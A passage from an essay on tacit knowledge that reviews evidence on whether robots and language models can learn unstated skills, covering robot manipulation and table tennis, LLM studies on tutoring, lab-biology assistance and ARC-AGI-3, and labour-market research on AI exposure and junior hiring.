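as small as possible. As *V-JEPA 2* (2025) explains, planning takes place in a control loop. The robot carries out the start of its plan, looks at the scene again and makes a new plan. This largely meets Suchman's objection to planning. It also keeps errors in the world model from building up over a long sequence, since each new picture corrects the planner's idea of where things are.

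The system controlled real robot arms without any training on the task or any score for success, whereas MuZero needed the scores from its games. The 62 hours of robot video are a small fraction of the demonstrations that π\*0.6 used. But picking up an object and putting it somewhere else is much simpler than folding a shirt, so this difference does not mean that planning is hundreds of times more efficient.

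V-JEPA 2 suggests that a machine can learn a lot about how objects move by watching them, without anyone describing the motion. Its predictions are still far from complete. In a test on kitchen videos, its five best guesses about what a person would do next included the right action about 40% of the time, which was a leading result. Ordinary video also leaves out force. A film of a baker shows how far the dough moves under her hands, but not how hard she pushes.

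### Playing table tennis against people

Table tennis lets researchers compare robots directly with skilled people, who take years to reach an advanced level. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024), a robot played 29 matches against people it had never faced. The robot was an industrial arm on rails that let it move four metres side to side and two metres toward or away from the table. It won 13 matches, or 45%. It beat all the beginners, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players, and lost every match against advanced players.

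The rules determine who wins each point, so the robot's losses must come from other parts of the task, such as seeing the ball, predicting its path, choosing a shot and moving in time. These losses do not show that a machine cannot play at an advanced level, and results from 2024 are a poor guide to how well robots can play now.

Later work has moved from arms on rails to robots with whole bodies, which also have to keep their balance as they swing. *From Hitter to Player* (2026) separates movement from strategy in a humanoid robot that plays competitively. It cites work on HITTER, an earlier humanoid player, and on a four-legged robot whose controller accounts for the ball's spin. The bread planner could separate movement from strategy in a similar way.

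### Working outside the laboratory

Physical Intelligence has also reported some results from real businesses. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry robot at a dry cleaner's that ran without human help 92% of the time, or all but about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. Another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, or one about every 22 seconds. It is hard to say how good this is without a figure for people doing the same work.

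π\*0.6 also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. A long run shows that the machine can keep going, but it does not show that everything it makes is good. If the robot attempted a drink every 200 seconds and succeeded 90% of the time, it would spoil about 23 drinks in 13 hours. A café might accept that if an employee was standing nearby, but probably not if the robot had to work alone.

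Long tasks are also difficult because the robot has to remember what it has already done. A cook can't tell by looking at dough whether she has salted it. Physical Intelligence announced in March 2026 that it had added short-term and long-term memory to its models so they could carry out tasks longer than ten minutes. π0.7 matched or outperformed specialised models on several tests that required memory.

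Nearly all of these figures come from the companies and laboratories that built the robots. These organizations also chose the tasks, the time limits and usually the people who judged whether an attempt succeeded. The table-tennis results are somewhat stronger evidence because the opponents were trying to win and the rules decided the points, although Google DeepMind still ran the matches. Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers train and run its models through a test version of its service in October 2026, according to Sacra, which researches private companies for investors. This may make outside testing easier, because an independent group could try the models on tasks, objects and rooms that the company had not chosen.

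### Touch and fragile materials

The baker judges dough by pressing it, but π\*0.6 and π0.7 rely on cameras and the positions of the robot's joints. This still gives them some indirect information about force. A simple controller for a joint applies a turning force of roughly

*τ* = *k*(*q*\* − *q*)

where *q*\* is the position the policy has asked for, *q* is the joint's actual position, and *k* is a constant. (The full controller also takes account of speed.) When a gripper pushes against something stiff, the joint lags further behind its target. A model that sees both positions could in principle learn to distinguish tight dough from slack dough by the size of the gap.

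This would be a crude substitute for a thumb, because friction and the weight of the arm also affect the gap. A pressure sensor on the gripper would measure the contact more directly. It is unclear how much touch information such a model would need for kneading, but a machine could in principle measure it.

Mistakes with laundry are also fairly easy to fix. If a sleeve slips out of the gripper, the robot can pick it up again and lose only a few seconds. Mistakes are harder to fix with cardboard, and with coffee, where a spill or a dropped filter handle counts as a failure. π0.7 can also peel vegetables and slice a courgette, where a bad cut is permanent. Badly torn dough may be closer to these cases, so a robot might need more practice or more corrections to knead dough than to fold shirts.

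### Judging the result

Robots have advanced most in movement, one of the four places where tacit knowledge could limit a planner. They now balance, hop, fold and pour without instructions describing how each movement should feel. They can also predict well enough to act over short periods, especially if they look again and replan. They perceive well through cameras but less well through touch, which a baker would use.

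Judging the result still seems to be the weakest of the four, because people have supplied the standard in every case. Engineers wrote scores for the bicycle robot, and RoboCook and V-JEPA 2 needed a target shape or picture. Table tennis is easy to umpire only because people agreed on the rules long ago. For laundry and espresso, human raters judged several aspects of quality and decided whether each attempt had succeeded.

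π\*0.6 takes over part of this work. Its value function learns to recognise progress and to notice when something has gone wrong, so nobody has to rate every movement. But it learns what counts as finished from the raters' decisions. When Amin and colleagues adopted the stricter standard for the T-shirt's collar, the robot practised on another 1,200 attempts, with a success label for each. A bakery would likewise need new scores whenever its customers' tastes changed.

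This requires extra work, which may be modest, but it does not prove that the goal is out of reach. Learning the new standard for the collar took 1,200 attempts. If learning a new standard for bread took as many loaves, a baker who spent one minute tasting each loaf would need 20 hours.

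## Tests of language models on practical expertise

Language models learn mostly from text, unlike robots, which learn manual skills from demonstrations and practice. Researchers have tested three ways a language model might still help with tasks that depend on knowledge people cannot put into words. Text records what experts did in particular cases, and a model may find a pattern there that no expert has described. A model can also advise someone who does the physical work, or try things for itself and learn from the results.

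### Learning from tutors' replies

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues gave a language model written records of maths tutoring for pupils in first to fifth grade and asked it to work out how expert teachers think. Each record leads up to a pupil's mistake, then gives a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given instead. In one, a tutor asks how many cookies Mike has left if he had four and ate three, and the pupil answers ten. The novice praises the attempt and awards a point, while the expert suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

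The researchers who collected these records had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis, a method others have used with surgeons. They turned the answers into a three-step guide: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues treated this guide as the best explanation experts could give of how they work.

They then gave 320 of the records to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. The version of this guide that they later used to train novices had eight steps. Among other things, it advised tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort first, ask questions that lead the pupil to the mistake, and encourage another try. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o write one guide without seeing any records, and another that used the records but had to have exactly three steps, like the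 guide from the interviews.

The main test was a preregistered experiment with people who had never tutored maths. Cho and colleagues recruited 100 people for each of the four guides and another 100 with no guide. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies, then wrote replies to five mistakes from other records. After exclusions, 456 people remained. GPT-4o rated each reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was. The table gives the experts' average score minus the novices' for the same mistakes, so a smaller number means the novices came closer to the experts.

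| Guidance | People | Expert's score minus novice's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 |
| Model's guide, written without records | 85 | 0.48 | −0.24 to 1.21 |
| Model's guide from records, three steps | 94 | 0.46 | −0.25 to 1.18 |
| Model's guide from records, any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

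The gap was 0.52 points smaller with the model's unrestricted guide than with the interview guide, a statistically significant difference. This does not show that the novices had become as good as experts, because the interval still allows for a gap of more than half a point in either direction. Cho and colleagues say they did not establish equality.

The model's guide outperformed the interview guide mainly on tone. It improved the caring score by 0.82 points more, which accounts for roughly four fifths of the difference in the average. The two guides did not differ clearly in usefulness. The interview guide listed encouraging the pupil as one of about ten strategies a tutor might choose, while the model's guide made it the first thing to write. The experts had therefore mentioned encouragement when asked, but the interviews seem to have missed how regularly it belongs at the start of a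 reply. This can be stated in one sentence, which makes it relational tacit knowledge.

Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o itself write replies to 122 mistakes, and found some evidence that the model had extracted more than politeness from the tutoring records. They replaced its guide with general tips that two American higher education institutions had published for tutors and teachers of any subject. The overall scores were about the same, so much of the guide's benefit was already available on public web pages. But replies based on the tutoring records scored higher for usefulness, by 0.40 points against one set of tips and 0.60 against the other. Replies based on tips for correcting students' writing scored lower overall, even after the researchers swapped in mathematical terms.

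When the guide was based on only one to three records, GPT-4o's replies scored near or below the experts' own. With many more records, they scored consistently higher. Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model from March 2024, gained nothing from the guides it wrote but did better with the guide from the interviews.

GPT-4o wrote the guides and also did most of the marking, which is a weakness of the study. To check the marks, Cho and colleagues asked eight people with tutoring experience to rate a sample of 40 replies without knowing where each had come from. The rank correlation between their average ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall. It was higher for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54), so the marks are more trustworthy on tone than on whether a reply would help a pupil learn. A Grok model that marked the same replies gave similar results. Nobody showed the replies to the pupils, so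 the experiment can't establish whether the pupils would have learned more.

The exclusions may also have made having a guide look somewhat better than having none. The attention check asked people about the steps in their guide, so those without a guide presumably could not fail it. Cho and colleagues excluded one person from the group without a guide and between 6 and 15 from each of the others. This imbalance matters less for the comparison between the model's guide and the interview guide.

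Tutoring by text also suits a language model unusually well, because everything the expert does is in the text. A transcript of a morning in the bakery would leave out how the dough felt and how hard the baker pushed. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can describe a skill better than the people who have it can, provided the records are complete. For kneading, someone would first have to make such records with sensors, and it is unclear whether a description in words would then help anyone knead much better.

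### Questioning a whole company

Sometimes the obstacle is finding out who knows what. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built a program that questions employees about a table of company data. It starts with only the table's name and column headings. After each answer, it revises its description of the table, scores the description out of ten and lists what is missing. It then either continues with the same employee or tries another, giving priority to anyone a colleague has recommended.

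The program reconstructed the full description in 94.9% of 864 simulations, or about 820 of them, and it could do so without speaking to the one specialist who had known everything at the start. Zuin and colleagues had spread the specialist's knowledge through each company much as a disease spreads. The rate at which someone passes on a fact falls with time *t*:

*β*(*t*) = *β*₀*e*^(−*γt*)

If *γ* is 0.1, for example, the rate falls to about 37% of its initial value after ten time steps. Many facts therefore reach some employees but never reach others, and the program has to piece them together.

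The employees in these simulations were also language models, and they could state every fact they knew about the table. The result supports the idea that a planner could collect relational tacit knowledge by asking enough people, though this would take many conversations (the 864 simulations took more than 300,000 interactions). The simulations didn't test how the program would cope with a lime-kiln operator who can't, or won't, say what he heard.

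### Help at the laboratory bench

A planner could also advise a person who does the physical work, but this would be enough only if the person could turn words into skilled movements and correct judgements. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

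The trial assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked by themselves on five tasks modelled on a virology workflow, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They were told the objectives and received safety training, but nobody taught them any techniques. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

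The main measure was how many people completed the three tasks at the core of the sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show a difference in either direction. One more success among the people with language models would have raised their rate to 6.5%.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, if half of novices could do a task alone, about 71% could do it with a language model's help. The interval includes no benefit and even a moderate loss, but they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They added this analysis, which was not in the original plan, because so few people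 had finished.

Other measures also tended to show a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step. 68.8% of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner.

Without a mentor or a language model, 55.3% of the novices learned cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for them. It depends on keeping things sterile and judging the health of cells by eye, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. By contrast, Collins found that no laboratory managed to build the new laser from written sources alone. One difference is that the novices could watch videos, which can show things that are easier to point at than to describe. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of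 any single language model. The novices also had eight weeks to practise and a clear test of whether their cells were alive.

### Answering experts' questions

Language models had already done very well on written questions about the same sort of work. The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model scored higher on it than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities.

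The test has 279 questions, 172 of which include images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of practical knowledge, not of whether someone could complete a whole piece of harmful work. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so a random guess is unlikely to be right. Zhang et al. say the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

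This result and the laboratory trial can both be right, because an expert wrote the test questions in technical language and included the details that matter. A novice has to notice those details before asking about them. A model might be able to explain exactly why a loaf has a dense, damp layer along the bottom, but that is little use to someone who hasn't cut the loaf open or who thinks all bread looks like that. In the trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded a picture.

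A novice also has trouble telling when the advice is bad. On one of the tasks, the models often made errors in technical details that an expert might have caught. People who used the models requested their first materials sooner than those who didn't, but chose the right ones about as often. Even when the advice is correct, the novice still has to perform the movements.

A simple calculation shows how a large gain on written questions could become a small one at the bench. Suppose that a novice notices and describes a problem properly half the time, receives the right answer with probability *a*, and carries out the remedy successfully one time in five. If these are independent, the chance of success is

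0.5 × *a* × 0.2

Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.95 turns a mediocre adviser into an excellent one, but increases the chance of success only from 5% to 9.5%. In groups the size of those in the trial, about four people would succeed with the mediocre adviser and seven with the excellent one. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the trial could easily have missed an effect of this kind. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculated that, with the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

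Zhang and colleagues had novices work on written and computer-based biology tasks, some of them for up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), so models can help novices a great deal when the whole task is on a screen. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that people miss some of what a model can offer because they ask poor questions or ignore good answers. The experiment is only roughly comparable with the laboratory trial, because the tasks differed and only ten people did the short written ones.

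Hong and colleagues say their trial is the largest and longest of its kind, but it is already dated. It ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and those who used them more did not do better. Newer models, or people more used to working with them, might produce a larger effect. The trial is therefore better evidence that written test scores overstate practical help than it is for the specific figure of 1.4.

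### Games without instructions

A planner with no teacher and no written advice has to learn by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of video games to test how well AI systems do this. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. A player can press a few keys or click on a square, and nothing changes until she acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to discover what the keys do, what the objects on the screen do, and what counts as winning.

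The first level of each game is easy and serves as a lesson, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To rule out luck, the designers ran a program that made a million random moves in each game, and required that it beat no level after the first. To check that people could learn the games, they had ten members of the public try each one, and kept it only if at least two completed every level. When the Foundation writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that somebody has solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all.

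The score depends on how many moves a system needs on its first encounter with a game. If a fairly good human player needs *h* moves for a level and the system needs *a*, its score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)²

with a cap on the credit for being faster than the human. A system that takes ten times as many moves gets 1%. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A system that finished only the first level of every game, with four times as many moves as the human, would have a total score of (1/4)²/15, or about 0.4%.

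When the games came out in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%: 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. Someone arguing for a limit on what machines can learn without being told could have cited these scores as strong evidence.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had already shown that a model's score can depend on its harness, the software that passes it the screen, sends back its moves and determines what it can keep from one move to the next. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let the model write short programs to search its own history. In one game, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concluded that the first result owed a lot to human design and decided to leave such harnesses out of its official rankings.

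OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official setup lowered its models' scores. OpenAI's own harness let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. With that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official rankings.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. On the same set of games, it scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long.

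The memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW also points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was obtained with the Standard harness. The 62.7% score is fairer to compare with the launch scores when measuring progress over time, while 99.9% is more relevant to what a machine can do when it is allowed to remember its own attempts, as any human player is.

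Astra scored higher with the reasoning it had retained than with the notes it had written for itself, but this gap may not be evidence of a machine version of tacit knowledge. ARC Prize calls the retained reasoning opaque because outsiders can't read it, and it may be little more than a fuller set of notes. ARC Prize also observed Astra turning unfamiliar games, whose rules it hadn't been told, into compact sets of logical rules in a shorthand it had made up, which is close to stating the games' rules explicitly.

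Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Astra's 62.7% may not be the highest score a model can reach with the Standard harness, because newer models have come out. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, is at the top of a general ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

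Like AlphaGo Zero, Astra learned to use things that nobody had stated to it, so it is another counterexample to premise 2. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it learned each game in about as many moves as a person, without playing millions of games first. Its quick learning may partly reflect earlier training, because OpenAI may have trained it on many similar games. The Foundation suspects that the training data for developers' models included large numbers of puzzles resembling its two previous tests. One Gemini model used the correct colour code for those puzzles, although nothing in the question mentioned it.

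The games also share some of the features that make Go easier for a machine than a craft is. The Foundation argued that today's models can automate work in fields their training covers well, if there is an exact measure of whether an answer is right. The games were meant to remove the advantage of prior knowledge of the field, but they still have an exact measure of success.

Astra's learning was also expensive. The run with the adapter cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the test set, or about $340 a game. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session in which they completed about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 a game.

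## Evidence from workplaces and the labour market

An AI system that can learn a skill may still cost too much to use, as the price of Astra's games suggests. Economists use records of hiring, pay and output to study what employers do. Some think tacit knowledge helps explain which jobs machines take over.

### Polanyi's paradox

The economist David Autor called this idea Polanyi's paradox. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he argued that programmers cannot automate a task unless they know its steps, so work that people understand only tacitly is hard to automate. His claim is close to premise 2 of the argument for a limit, that a planner can use only what somebody has stated to it, but he applied his claim to the whole economy.

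Bookkeepers, filing clerks and assembly workers mostly follow steps that can be written down, and many earn middling wages. Managers and professionals rely more on judgement and persuasion, while cleaners, cooks and carers have to adapt to unfamiliar rooms and other people. His argument therefore implies that computers should replace work in the middle of the pay scale and leave a larger share of jobs at both ends. Economists call this pattern job polarization, and Autor found it in American employment over about three decades.

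In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, a commentary on Autor's paper, Lynch called Autor's argument compelling but offered other explanations for stagnant wages and rising inequality. Even if computers caused the polarization, most of it happened while they ran on rules people wrote, so it is evidence about machines for which premise 2 was roughly true.

Autor discussed two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings, as in warehouses where robots carry whole shelves to people who pick out the goods. They can also let a machine learn from examples, although in 2014 he thought the results were uneven. He has since become less confident that tacit knowledge protects a job. The subtitle of his 2022 paper *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* ends in "vast uncertainty". In a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*, he wrote that AI learns from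 examples and gains abilities nobody explicitly taught it. He hoped this would let people with less training do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and other experts.

### The call centre

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies a case in which software may have passed on experts' skill to beginners. A software company gave its customer-support agents an assistant based on a language model. During each text chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could send, change or ignore.

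The company introduced the assistant to different agents at different times, so Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Suppose the first group goes from 20 solved problems a day to 25, while the second goes from 20 to 22 over the same months. The estimated effect is

(25 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 3

problems a day, because the first group would probably have gained the other two anyway.

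In the published study of 5,172 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by an average of 15%, but the gains were very uneven. A 2023 draft put the improvement for new and low-skilled agents at 34%. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), summarising the draft, reports that the most skilled and experienced agents did not benefit significantly. In the published version, these agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

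Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond infer that the assistant spread the best agents' practices to the others. Its developers had trained it on the company's past chats and set it to favour the kind of reply that top agents gave. Beginners gained most and top agents little, as would be expected if the assistant passed on what top agents already did. Weaker agents also came to word their messages more like stronger agents did.

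Software faults sometimes left agents without suggestions. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant for some time still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. They seem to have learned from it, since an assistant that only saved them typing would not have helped then.

Other factors could explain part of the gain. The assistant could point agents to technical documents, so some of what beginners learned may have been product facts the company had already written down. The language model also wrote fluent, polite English before it was trained on the company's chats. The best agents may have gained little because they had less room to improve, whatever kind of knowledge the assistant provided.

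*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment with customer-service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI improved the agents' interactions with customers but did not help resolve more of the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the top agents. As in the call centre, the changes extended to work that the AI did not directly assist. But better interactions without better solutions would represent only a limited part of an expert's skill.

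It is also unclear whether the best agents' practices were tacit. Testing this would have required asking those agents for a manual and comparing its effect with the assistant's, which is the kind of comparison made in the experiment on guidance derived from tutors' replies. In the call centre, as in tutoring, the whole exchange was in writing, so the developers had complete records of the expert at work. The call-centre study is good evidence that a machine can learn useful practices from such records without anyone stating them as rules.

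### Young workers in exposed jobs

If machines learn from text, they may replace knowledge people learn from books before they replace knowledge people gain on the job. This would hurt new graduates more than their older colleagues. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, suggest this as a possible explanation for a gap they found in American payroll data.

The data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then tracked employment by age within each group.

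Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace, it would have reached 1.10 times its starting level, but it was at 0.89. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

A year earlier, the same calculation gave 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses. The gap among young workers came mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, since they did not leave exposed jobs at a higher rate.

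Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, likewise find that AI exposure correlates with falling employment only among younger workers. They estimate that the effect on overall unemployment has been slight.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The table compares employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. It uses a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, and the intervals follow from the published standard errors.

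| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap in growth, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Scope for working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Taking education into account changes the estimates by far the most. This may be because something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. But if AI replaces book learning, jobs that need degrees are the ones it should affect, so taking education into account would remove part of the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues want to measure. They treat the estimates with and without education as the two ends of a range.

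The timing is also hard to interpret. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs had already risen and fallen relative to the least exposed jobs during the pandemic. It has dropped about 30 percentage points from its 2020 peak, but about 13 of those points only reversed the earlier boom. The ADP firms are not typical of the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, where the margin of error included zero. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted that survey may explain some of the difference.

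The evidence that book learning explains the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score each job from 1 to 10 for "codified" knowledge, which people can learn from courses and texts, and again for tacit knowledge. They then averaged the scores by occupation. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores. The codified result is no longer statistically significant when the analysis controls for the share of graduates, but the tacit result remains.

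These scores reflect how people usually learn a skill, not whether anyone can state it. The model's instructions listed medicine as codified because medical schools teach it, although bedside diagnosis was one of Polanyi's examples of tacit knowledge. They listed negotiation and work with machines as tacit. The model also worked only from written job descriptions, which are likely to omit much of what workers know but have never put into words.

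More direct evidence comes from how people use Claude, Anthropic's language model. Where people handed tasks over to the model in a larger share of requests, young workers' employment grew more slowly, by about ten percentage points for each standard deviation increase in that share. Where people more often worked with the model on a task, employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster. This supports the idea that AI replaces some people's work and assists other people's, but it doesn't support any particular account of the knowledge involved.

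### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute more of the fall in junior hiring to working from home. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025.

The jobs most exposed to AI are often the ones people can do from home, so a study that looks only at AI may pick up the effect of remote work. Lambert and Schindler first considered each separately and found that the junior share of new hires fell by around five percentage points by 2025 in an occupation two standard deviations higher on either measure. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

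Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis with the ADP data and got nearly the opposite result. For 2025, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.06 percentage points in the junior share of hires. Including remote work increased the fall to 1.52 points, while the estimate for remote work went from slightly negative to slightly positive. They attribute the disagreement to differences in the samples. They also defined junior workers by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role. AI exposure and remote work overlap so much that small differences in data can change which of them appears to matter.

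Other evidence suggests that AI was not the original cause. The Harvard economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the New York Fed found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm to pay from AI exposure.

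Tacit knowledge could also be part of the remote-work explanation. Tanaka noticed the twist in the dough because she was standing beside the baker. A junior employee whose seniors work from home has fewer chances to learn this way, so she may take longer to become worth her salary. Firms would then hire fewer beginners because tacit knowledge is hard for people to pass on, regardless of what machines can do with it.

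### Graduate unemployment

Wu (September 2026) finds no spike in graduate unemployment. *Class of 2026*, from the American research institute EPI, reports that unemployment among young graduates has risen over the last three years. The two findings are compatible if the rise was gradual. Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. EPI takes this as a sign that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* adds that graduates' position had been getting worse for years before many firms used AI. Only 3.7% of firms reported using it in September 2023.

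These figures make a large effect on overall unemployment unlikely, but they do not rule out the gap in the payroll data. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed, even though she is missing from the occupation she trained for.

### Pay for experience

If experienced workers have tacit knowledge that AI cannot replace, their pay should hold up better than beginners' pay. Davis, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in February 2026, looked for this pattern in 205 occupations. He used the experience premium as a stand-in for tacit knowledge:

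premium = (experienced wage − entry wage) / entry wage

In the median occupation, experienced workers earned 40% more than beginners, equivalent to $28 an hour compared with $20. This premium was below 10% for fast-food cooks and dry cleaners, and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts.

Across all the occupations, Davis found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since 2022. He then allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the premium. In occupations with no premium, wage growth was 0.28 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure. At the median premium it was 0.05 points lower, too small a difference to distinguish from zero, and at the 90th percentile it was about 0.2 points higher. A straight line through the first two estimates reaches zero at a premium of about 49%.

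Davis concludes that AI replaces beginners' book learning but complements the tacit knowledge of experienced workers. He argues that tasks requiring book learning are expert work for a beginner but routine work for a senior colleague.

The differences are in the direction he expected but small, and the premium is only a rough measure of tacit knowledge. Firms may pay more for long service to keep people from leaving, or because experienced workers bring clients with them. The premium also misses tacit knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as much of Collins's collective kind, because employers have no reason to pay extra for it, however hard it is for a machine to acquire.

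Davis also warns that if firms stop hiring beginners because AI is cheaper, they will eventually run short of experienced workers, since people usually gain tacit knowledge in entry-level jobs. Firms would then have fewer experts to give the demonstrations and corrections that robots and other programs learn from.

### Why a job might survive

Employment records do not distinguish jobs that survive because nobody can automate the skill from jobs that survive for reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge. The law may require a licensed person, as it does for much of what lawyers do. Hotel guests may like to know that a baker made their bread, even if they could not tell it from a machine's. A small bakery may be unable to afford a robot, or its owner may not have tried one yet.

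A job can also disappear while the skill it required remains tacit. Factories that adopted the Chorleywood process, for example, no longer needed a baker's feel for the dough. Falling employment is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge in a job was explicit.

None of these studies measures tacit knowledge directly. To do that, researchers would need to run something like the chick-sexing experiment in many occupations, asking experts what they do and testing whether beginners could work from the answers. Economists could then check whether jobs with the least teachable skills lasted longer than others with similar laws, costs and rates of AI use. Even then, they would learn only how long the skill delayed automation, because a job that has survived so far may still be automated later.

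## Forecasts that rest on the need for practice

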